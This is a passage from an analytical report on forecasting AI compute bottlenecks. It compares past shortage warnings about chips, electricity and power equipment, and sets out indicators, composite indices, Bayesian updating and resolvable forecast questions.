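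Whether the shortage counts as a fall in car production depends on the comparison. The August forecast for 2021 was 8.3% above 2020 output, which implies output of about 74.6 million in 2020. Even after the cut, the 2021 forecast was slightly higher than that. A prediction that output would fall below its 2020 level would therefore have looked wrong, while a prediction of a shortfall against carmakers' plans would have been right. Whether AI scaling has stalled also depends on the comparison used.

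Long lead times can also predict a glut. Their previous peak, in 2018, came before a year of falling chip sales. In April 2021, Susquehanna's Christopher Rolland warned that chipmakers might be shipping more than customers needed. He was eventually right about the risk, but lead times kept growing for another year before chipmakers started to worry about unsold stock. A chipmaker that cut production in response to his warning would have done so during the worst of the shortage.

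Forecasts of how long the shortage would last did somewhat better. Hamling, Bucaille and Crossan of Deloitte predicted that many types of chips would stay scarce throughout 2022, though less severely than during most of 2021. Lost vehicle production did fall by about two-thirds. But they were too pessimistic about computer chips, whose makers had excess stock before the year ended.

### US utilities' demand forecasts

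Forecasts of electricity demand are another kind of warning, because they imply that a utility will run short unless it adds capacity. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared the forecasts that 12 western US utilities made in the mid-2000s with actual demand up to 2014. Eleven of the 12 overestimated growth in electricity use. On average they forecast growth of 1.6% a year, but actual growth was about zero.

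They did somewhat better on peak demand, which matters more for shortages because a utility needs enough capacity for its busiest hour. Eight of the 11 utilities that published peak forecasts overestimated growth. The table gives yearly growth rates for five of the utilities.

| Utility | Electricity use: forecast | Electricity use: actual | Peak demand: forecast | Peak demand: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
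| Portland General Electric | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Public Service Company of New Mexico | 2.2% | −1.4% | 1.9% | −0.8% |
| PacifiCorp | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Los Angeles | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Sierra Pacific | 1.4% | −0.9% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The Los Angeles and Sierra Pacific utilities overestimated total electricity use but underestimated peak demand. Someone who checked only total use would have called both forecasts false alarms, even though the utilities needed more capacity at peak times than they had forecast.

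The 2008 recession explains much of the overestimate. But utilities kept overestimating for years afterwards, because they expected the economy to recover as quickly as it had from earlier recessions. They lowered each new forecast, but not by enough.

These errors predate the boom in AI data centers, so applying the same correction to today's forecasts would be a mistake. One cause could carry over, though. Carvallo and colleagues found that utilities with more industrial customers tended to make larger errors. Such customers often tell a utility when they plan to arrive or expand, but rarely when they plan to close or shrink. Data center developers have the same incentive to announce growth early, which adds to the phantom demand in today's forecasts.

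### Would the internet use half of US electricity?

An earlier warning about computers and electricity was much further off. Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" (Forbes, 31 May 1999) that creating, storing and moving 2 megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), which reprints the text, reports that the underlying paper put the internet's share of US electricity at 8% in 1998 and predicted 50% in 2008. Huber and Mills had prepared that paper for the Greening Earth Society, which a coal industry association funded.

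If the internet used 8 of every 100 units of US electricity in 1998 and all other uses stayed at 92, the prediction required the internet to use 92 units by 2008, half the total. Total US electricity use would then rise 84% in ten years, or more than 6% a year.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, including Jonathan Koomey, challenged the starting figure. *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999) replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data and more accurate estimates, which cut his total for the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. That would reduce the internet's share from 8% to about 1%.

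Mills was also wrong about the early trend. Koomey reports in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* that US electricity use grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000 than in the previous four years, even though the economy grew faster. That comparison ends long before 2008, but even the overestimates that Carvallo and colleagues examined put growth at no more than 2.6% a year, so the western utilities weren't seeing a boom on the scale Mills had predicted.

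Mills still had defenders. In *Mark Mills*, a post about the electricity used by electronic devices in homes and offices, Lewis (2009) asked whether Mills had been a prophet. Total use by these devices is a much easier test to pass than his original claim, because it includes devices and uses that have nothing to do with the internet.

Researchers showed within months that Mills was wrong about how much electricity was used in 1998, whereas the utilities' mistake could be found only by waiting for the result. Anyone assessing a forecast of AI's power demand should therefore check its estimate of current use first.

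### Warnings that AI would run out of power

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has made some of the most specific public predictions about AI bottlenecks since 2023:

- **August 2023:** The United States would go from a shortage of silicon to a shortage of electricity within two years, which might hinder AI (China Daily (2023)).
- **March 2024:** Electricity and transformers would run short in 2025 (New Atlas' *Elon Musk*).
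- **April 2024:** Chips had been the main constraint so far, but electricity would be crucial in the next year or two (BusinessLIVE (2024)).
- **January 2026:** The industry would very soon, perhaps later that year, produce more chips than it could turn on (Fortune (2026)).

When judging these warnings, it is easy to confuse whether the input was scarce, whether it was the next input to limit AI compute, and whether AI scaling slowed as a result.

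| Warning | Was the input scarce? | Did it become the main limit? | Did scaling slow as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | in some regions | no, packaging and then memory did | no |
| March 2024 | yes, especially transformers | no, packaging and then memory did | no |
| April 2024 | in some regions | no, memory did | no |
| January 2026 | in some regions | no clear sign by early December | no |

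Musk was right that power equipment would be scarce. Waits for large transformers averaged more than two years in 2025. Some data centers are also short of grid power. Fortune reported that two in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty for years before getting electricity.

He was wrong about what would limit AI next, since packaging and then memory turned out to be in shorter supply. The best evidence for his 2026 warning would be large numbers of chips sitting idle for lack of power. But the largest idle stock reported this year, the Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong, was idle because China had not yet approved its import.

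The power shortage also didn't stop AI compute from growing quickly. OpenAI's power capacity, for example, tripled in 2025. Growth in chip sales did fall from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× since 2024, but this doesn't support the 2023 warning about electricity, because most of the slowdown came while packaging was the bottleneck, well before Musk's August 2025 deadline.

Warnings about chips were more accurate but just as easy to extrapolate too far. In April 2024, Musk said a lack of advanced chips was hampering the training of xAI's Grok 2, which took about 20,000 H100s, and that its successor would need 100,000. The shortage was real, but AI companies have since built much larger clusters.

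There have been misses too, such as TrendForce's forecast in October 2025 that high-bandwidth memory would get cheaper in 2026.

Nobody can yet calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for warnings of an AI stall. The ratio depends on the hit rate, which is the number of correct warnings divided by the number of stalls, and no shortage since 2023 has clearly caused a stall. There have been some false alarms, but they don't show whether the same signals would appear before a real stall. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that longer lead times would slow AI labs hasn't come true yet.

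### Why warnings fail

The most basic difficulty is that there are few independent cases. Suppose an indicator has caught two of three shortages and raised one false alarm in five calm periods. The ratio of its false-alarm rate to its hit rate is 0.3 (20% ÷ 67%), which looks useful. If it had missed one more shortage and raised one more false alarm, the ratio would be 1.2 (40% ÷ 33%), which is worse than chance.

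A large number of observations can hide this problem. Berg and Pattillo's 122 pre-crisis months could come from as few as seven countries, because each country contributes up to 20 months, and several of those countries were in the same Asian crisis. The same recession affected the western utilities' errors, and Musk's warnings repeat much the same view. If he keeps predicting a power shortage for next year, he may eventually be right, but his warnings won't help anyone predict when the shortage will come.

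Forecasters who warn about a single input also tend to underestimate substitutes, such as on-site gas turbines and rented chips. Many correctly identify a shortage but assume that it will stop everyone who needs the input.

Warnings also change behavior. Berg and Pattillo note that governments and lenders may act on a signal and prevent the crisis, so a successful indicator can stop working once researchers publish it. An indicator can also cause a crisis if investors watch it so closely that a bad reading starts a panic. Reports of long transformer waits could similarly prompt early orders that lengthen the queue.

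Revised data can make an indicator look better or worse than it was at the time. In late 2021, Susquehanna changed how it calculated chip lead times and revised its earlier estimates, so a test using the new figures would include information that buyers didn't have in 2020. One of the models that Berg and Pattillo examined explained 69% of the variation with the original data, but only 44% after the data were revised and three countries were added. The model failed to predict which countries would suffer most in 1997.

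Finally, forecasters often choose thresholds after they know the result. Suppose someone treats a chip wait above 16 weeks as a signal that carmakers will lose many vehicles in the first half of the next year. The wait was 25.5 weeks in October 2022, according to Transport Topics' *Chip Delivery Times Shrank Rapidly in October as Supply Crunch Subsides*, and carmakers lost about 524,000 vehicles in the first half of 2023. The signal was correct if "many" means 500,000 and a false alarm if it means a million. Definitions of a currency crisis are just as flexible, and Edison found more crises than Kaminsky and colleagues by using a slightly lower threshold.

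### Can a false alarm be useful?

A warning may prompt companies to expand supply and so prevent the shortage. The scoring method unfairly counts such a warning as a false alarm.

This defense is reasonable only if the demand arrived and new supply met it. That happened in 2025, when AI companies kept buying more chips and TSMC almost doubled its packaging capacity. It isn't clear how much the warnings contributed, since TSMC could see its own customers' orders. The defense doesn't apply to the internet warning, because the predicted demand never came and any new coal plants built in response would have been wasted.

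The western utilities fall in between. They added roughly as much capacity as they had planned, despite weak demand growth. Some of the new capacity replaced about 2.5 GW of retired plants, and some may have helped the utilities that had underestimated peak demand. But the rest may have come earlier than customers needed it.

The chip shortage also prompted a lot of investment. fDi Intelligence reports that companies pledged a record $83 billion for foreign semiconductor projects in 2021. These projects probably did little to end the shortage, because new chip factories take years to build. Rolland attributed the shorter waits in late 2022 mainly to weaker demand. The investment might still help prevent a later shortage, but that would be different from relieving the shortage the warning was about.

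An indicator can help a company decide whether to order early even if it is usually wrong. Suppose ordering a transformer a year early costs an extra $10 million in financing and storage. A 24-week delay at a site with 100,000 chips could cost about $970 million, so ordering early is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1% chance of preventing that delay. But someone who predicted a delay whenever the chance exceeded 1% would be wrong almost every time.

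Forecasters can avoid some of this ambiguity by making their warnings conditional. For example, they could predict that packaging will stay scarce through 2025 unless TSMC raises its capacity by at least half. The forecast would be wrong if the shortage ended even though TSMC had added little capacity, but it wouldn't count as a false alarm if the shortage ended because TSMC had doubled capacity.

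## How can the signals be tracked and combined?

One person can track AI infrastructure bottlenecks in a spreadsheet, using mostly free sources. The table lists 14 indicators, with a recent issue of each in brackets. The Institute for Supply Management (ISM) bases its supplier deliveries index on a monthly survey of US purchasing managers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains the GPU rental indices, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the construction data. The delays and leads are rough estimates.

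| Indicator and publisher | Unit | Frequency (recent issue) | Delay | Expected lead | Tighter when | Main bias | Free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer waits, Wood Mackenzie | weeks | irregular (second quarter of 2025) | months | about 2 years | waits lengthen | early orders | headline figures |
| Turbine backlog and shipments, GE Vernova | GW | quarterly (September 2026) | about a month | 2–5 years | backlog grows faster than shipments | includes reserved slots | yes |
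| Supplier deliveries, ISM | index | monthly (October 2026) | days | months at most | above 50 | covers all manufacturing | headline figures |
| Capacity shortfall, PJM | MW | each auction (July 2026) | days | about 2 years | shortfall grows | phantom demand in forecasts | yes |
| Large-load requests, ERCOT | GW | irregular (September 2026) | weeks | several years | top tier grows faster than approvals | phantom demand | yes |
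| Blocked or delayed projects, Data Center Watch | dollars | quarterly (second quarter of 2026) | months | 1–4 years | more capacity lost for longer | counts moved projects as lost | yes |
| Export rules, BIS | dated events | irregular (November 2026) | none | days to months | depends on the country | governments reverse rules | yes |
| AI scam losses, FBI | dollars | yearly (2025) | months | none known | no clear direction | depends on victims mentioning AI | yes |
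| Suspect parts, ERAI | number of parts | yearly (2025) | months | usually lags | undelivered orders rise | depends on testing | annual summary |
| Purchase commitments, Nvidia | dollars | quarterly (October 2026) | 3 weeks | about a year | they grow faster than prices | longer contracts | yes |
| DRAM contract prices, TrendForce | % change | quarterly (fourth quarter of 2026) | about a week | 2–4 months | rises speed up | contract price caps | summaries |
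| GPU rents, SemiAnalysis | dollars per hour | hourly | hours | little or none | rents rise | uneven market | H100 one-year index |
| Construction progress, Epoch AI | MW | continuous (December 2026) | weeks | 5 months to 3.6 years | opening dates slip | mostly US sites | yes |
| AI chip sales, Epoch AI | computing power | quarterly (October 2026) | months | none, measures the outcome | growth falls below 2.5× a year | estimated from revenue | yes |

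The transformer survey is more than a year old, so a forecaster should supplement it with equipment makers' orders and prices. The two fraud indicators help track political pressure and confirm shortages, but they shouldn't change a forecast of compute.

Data center construction is hard to track. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting* points out that the US government publishes monthly data on power plant projects but nothing similar for data centers. SynMax benefits from that gap because it sells satellite tracking. SemiAnalysis also sells its tracker, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI's *Overview* offers its data as a free download.

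Epoch AI often estimates a site's power by counting the cooling units in satellite images. Where other evidence was available for comparison, these estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference value. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Estimating world capacity could therefore mean multiplying the database's total by anything from 1.3 to 3.3, so the database is much better for spotting delays at known sites.

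Anyone can do a basic check of those sites, because free Sentinel-2 satellite images show cleared land and new roofs. The time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), so slow progress at a site doesn't necessarily mean a delay.

### Keeping the record

Forecasters should save the first published value of each indicator, because publishers revise their data. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Global Supply Chain Pressure Index (GSCPI), a monthly measure of strain on world trade, was 1.28 for September 2026. The August value was first 1.06, according to 每日经济新闻's *美国9月全球供应链压力指数1.28，前值1.06* (2026), but the New York Fed later raised it to 1.20, according to 信報財經新聞's *紐約聯儲行指9月全球供應鏈壓力上升*. The September increase was therefore 0.22 from the first August value, but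 only 0.08 from the revised one.

Revisions change even old values of the index. PYMNTS's *Fed Data Shows Global Supply Chain Pressure Hits 4-Year High* gave the record, from December 2021, as 4.47. Two months later, Derby's (2026) *NY Fed says supply chain pressures eased in June* gave it as 4.44, and by October it was 4.43. These changes are tiny, but larger ones, such as the revisions to Susquehanna's chip lead times, can distort a test of an indicator.

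The record should also specify units precisely, because the same data center can have several different costs per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which excludes some other IT equipment, $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling. If the 241 GW US pipeline is measured in total power, building it would cost about $7.2 trillion, rather than the $10.6 trillion obtained from the server figure.

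Each new value is easiest to interpret against the indicator's own history. ISM's supplier deliveries index was 59.1 in October, up 0.1 from September, according to Plant Services' *ISM Report*. A value above 50 means that deliveries got slower, so they slowed in both months even though the index barely changed. GE Vernova's contracted turbine total grew by an average of 15 GW a quarter over the past year, so the latest increase of 6 GW was small, although the queue still got longer.

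A simple rule is to count a signal when an indicator is in the tightest fifth of its past readings. The forecaster should choose that threshold before looking at the next value. The rule won't work for the FBI's figures on AI-related losses because the series is too short.

### Finding a second signal

A forecaster should raise an alarm only when a second signal with a different cause supports the first. This is especially important when buyers are stockpiling, which can distort orders, backlogs, waits and prices at once. GEP's *GLOBAL MANUFACTURERS ACCELERATE STOCKPILING TO MITIGATE FUTURE INFLATION AND SHORTAGES* (2026) reports that buyers were stockpiling in November. A forecaster should therefore pair these measures with physical evidence.

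| Input | Signal from orders, prices or rules | Evidence from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | DRAM prices rise faster | powered data centers wait for chips |
| Electrical equipment | turbine backlog grows faster than shipments | finished buildings lack transformers or generators |
| Grid connections | PJM's shortfall grows | finished sites wait for approval to switch on |
| Trade permission | a new export rule takes effect | server prices rise faster in the restricted country than elsewhere |
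| Money | cloud companies cut capex guidance | construction stops at sites that have power and equipment |

General surveys can also offer some support. One manufacturer told ISM in October that any commodity used in data centers was "in a crunch", according to IndustryWeek's *October ISM Report*. But the overall index is weak evidence about AI because it also reflects other problems. Of the negative comments in that survey, 41% mentioned longer lead times, 25% tariffs and 21% the Iran war.

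Two datasets from the same publisher may not be independent. Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a data center contains, so it infers them from its estimates of who owns which chips. It also assumes that chips go into use one quarter after their sale. Its estimates of computing power at each site therefore can't independently confirm its chip sales figures. The buildings and cooling units in its images are a better check on those figures.

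GPU rental prices have a similar problem. SemiAnalysis builds its one-year H100 index from a survey of cloud companies and their customers, then checks it against transactions, including some it helped arrange. Its hourly index limits jumps when the mix of sellers changes, which makes it more reliable than a simple average, but a second provider's index is still a useful check.

### Dated events and quarterly reviews

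Forecasters should keep a separate log of rule changes, recording when each rule is announced, takes effect and expires, and which countries and products it covers. For early 2027, the log would include the possible return of suspended US and Chinese controls on 10 January and a license requirement for some data centers serving Chinese customers from 17 February. Forecasters should add new rules as they appear, because a rule could be announced and enforced before the next review.

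The log should also record changes in measurement, since adding an existing site to a database such as Epoch AI's would raise its total without any new construction. Epoch AI estimated in September that its database covered 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites. The estimate rose to 46% by December, but that increase is well within the margin of error.

Everything else can wait for a quarterly review. A good time is after Nvidia's results in February, May, August and November, because most other companies have reported by then. The forecaster then updates the values, checks that each source still publishes, and records a new probability with the reasons for any change.

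The review should also score forecasts that have resolved. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. A few scores are weak evidence of skill, but the written reasons can show which signals the forecaster relied on too heavily.

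### How the New York Fed combines 27 series

It is tempting to turn all these indicators into one number. The GSCPI is a well-documented example of how to do so. Benigno, di Giovanni and colleagues (2022), in *The GSCPI*, combine 27 data series:

- **Manufacturing surveys (21 series):** delivery times, order backlogs and stocks of purchased goods in China, the euro area, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States
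- **Shipping costs (2 series):** the Baltic Dry Index for raw materials and the Harpex index for container ships
- **Air freight prices (4 series):** flights from the United States to Asia and Europe, and from each of them to the United States

Deliveries can slow because factories close or because customers order more. The index is supposed to capture only supply problems, so Benigno and colleagues estimate how each survey series normally responds to new orders in the current month and the previous two. They keep the part that new orders don't explain:

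supply pressure = actual value − value predicted from new orders

If delivery times are 10 points worse than average, and the level of new orders would normally make them 6 points worse, only the other 4 points count as supply pressure. For shipping and air freight, Benigno and colleagues measure demand using new orders and purchases of materials across all seven economies.

They then use principal component analysis to extract a common factor, the movement that the series share. This method gives a large weight to a series that usually moves with the others and a small weight to one that moves by itself. The New York Fed scales the result so that zero is the historical average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. When data for a series hasn't arrived yet, the method fills the gap with an estimate based on the common factor, which is one reason for the later revisions.

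Removing the effect of demand would be a mistake in an index meant to predict AI compute. If AI companies order twice as much memory as factories can make, the wait gets longer because of demand. The adjustment would remove much of that increase, although data centers would still be short of memory. It would help only in finding out whether supply had worsened. Benigno and colleagues think that even after the adjustment, their index still reflected some changes in demand during the global financial crisis.

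### What does the index predict?

Most of the evidence concerns inflation. Using data from January 1997 to February 2022, Benigno and colleagues estimated how inflation changed over the 16 months after an unexpected rise in the index. Producer prices in the United States and the euro area responded gradually, as disruptions worked through supply chains, and more slowly than they did to oil price shocks. Consumer prices responded much less.

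Other work supports the link. The economics blog Econbrowser found that the index was a significant factor in a model of US inflation from 1998 to 2019, so the relationship doesn't depend entirely on the pandemic. In February 2023, the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics found a strong association between the index and producer and consumer prices. But both findings come from fitting past data, which is easier than predicting the future, and neither tests whether the index predicts data center construction.

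The timing of the inflation signal is also uncertain. O'Trakoun (2025) points out in *How Constrained Are Global Supply Chains?* that the index spiked in 2020 but inflation didn't that year. Inflation surged in 2021, so the spike was a false alarm if we expect inflation to follow within a few months, but it might count as a hit if we allow more time.

### Why an average can hide the bottleneck

A forecaster who used the GSCPI to track AI bottlenecks would have missed the start of the AI memory shortage and later reacted to a surge that apparently had a different cause. The index was below its historical average in November 2025, according to PYMNTS. By then DRAM prices were rising sharply and nearly all HBM was taken. The index jumped from 0.68 to 1.82 in April 2026, but Derby attributes that year's surge to the war in the Middle East, which nearly stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

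The index is meant to measure pressure across world trade, so this isn't really a failure. O'Trakoun describes a similar divergence in 2025, when a World Bank index of container shipping delays was near its 2021–22 level while the GSCPI was close to normal. Attacks on ships in the Red Sea had disrupted container routes much more than supply chains as a whole.

An average is a particularly poor guide to compute because of the minimum rule. Suppose memory is 3 standard deviations tighter than usual and five other inputs are each 0.6 standard deviations looser. The average pressure is zero, but if memory is the binding constraint, its shortage limits how fast capacity can grow. Principal component analysis can hide the shortage further, because an input that runs short while the others are plentiful may get a small weight. RAND's vulnerability scores avoid this problem by rating each component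 separately.

If 14 independent indicators each give a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Grouping them into seven pairs, and raising an alarm only when both signals in a pair agree, cuts this to about 2%. But if each signal catches 80% of shortages independently, a pair catches only 64%.

A forecaster should therefore keep a separate record for each input and treat two independent signals about the same input as an alarm. A single signal is a reason to look for more evidence. An average across inputs can help show whether problems are spreading, but it shouldn't replace the separate records.

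### Updating a probability

The formula for updating odds with a noise-to-signal ratio is a form of Bayes' rule, which can also combine several signals. The inputs in this example are invented because there is no recent stall to estimate them from. A forecaster starts with a 20% probability of a stall within two years. A signal appears before 80% of stalls and in 40% of calm periods, so its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.5.

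Out of 100 similar periods, 20 would lead to a stall, and the signal would appear in 16 of them. It would also appear in 32 of the 80 calm periods. A stall therefore follows 16 of the 48 signals:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 33%

Suppose the forecaster then sees a second signal with the same success rates. If it is independent of the first, it would appear in 12.8 of the 16 remaining stall cases and 12.8 of the 32 calm ones, so the probability of a stall rises to 50%.

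That is too high if both signals reflect the same orders. For instance, Nvidia's commitments to buy memory and SK Hynix's statement that its memory is sold out may partly describe the same contracts. Suppose that once the first signal has appeared, the second also appears in 95% of stall cases and 90% of calm ones. Both signals would then appear in 15.2 of the 16 stall cases and 28.8 of the 32 calm ones, and the probability of a stall would rise only from 33% to 35%.

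| Evidence | Probability of a stall |
|---|---|
| Before any signal | 20% |
| The signal doesn't appear | 8% |
| One signal | 33% |
| Two signals, mostly from the same orders | 35% |
| Two independent signals | 50% |
| Three independent signals | 67% |

The answer also depends on the starting probability. One signal raises a 10% forecast to 18% and a 40% forecast to 57%. If the signal appears in 60% of calm periods instead of 40%, it raises the original 20% forecast only to 25%. A forecaster who can't choose between such inputs should report the range of results. Determining whether two signals share a cause will often matter more than refining either signal's success rate.

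### Four questions to forecast

The questions below cover grid access, export controls, delivery times and a possible stall. Each has a date, a threshold and a source for the answer.

| Question | Settled by | Source | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will PJM's capacity auction for 2029/30 fall more than 6,831 MW short of its target? | 31 January 2027 | PJM's auction results | shortfalls of about 6,500 MW and 6,831 MW in the last two auctions |
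| Will the US Affiliates Rule be in force on 1 February 2027? | 1 February 2027 | BIS notices | on hold until 10 January, after an earlier extension |
| Will GE Vernova ship at least 15 GW of gas turbines in 2027? | 31 March 2028 | GE Vernova's quarterly results | a recent rate of 12 GW a year |
| Will the computing power of AI chips sold be less than 1.6 times its year-earlier level in every quarter of 2027? | 30 June 2028 | Epoch AI's chip sales data | recent growth of about 2.5× a year |

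If PJM postpones the auction beyond the deadline or a source stops publishing, the question should be void. For the chip question, the figures for 2026 and 2027 should come from the same release, so that a change in Epoch AI's method doesn't look like a change in growth.

The threshold of 1.6 is about half the recent growth rate on a logarithmic scale, since two years at 1.6× give roughly the same growth as one year at 2.5×. As in the earlier test for a stall, all four quarters have to fall below the threshold, so a stall that began in the middle of 2027 would not count until a later version of the question covered 2028.

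The IT power of the largest data center would be a worse test because it can stay flat between the openings of very large sites. According to Epoch AI, that record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3× a year).

Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus can provide a second opinion if their questions use the same measure and deadline. A forecast of when AI will reach human-level ability isn't comparable with the chip question, because better algorithms could bring that date forward even if chip sales stalled.
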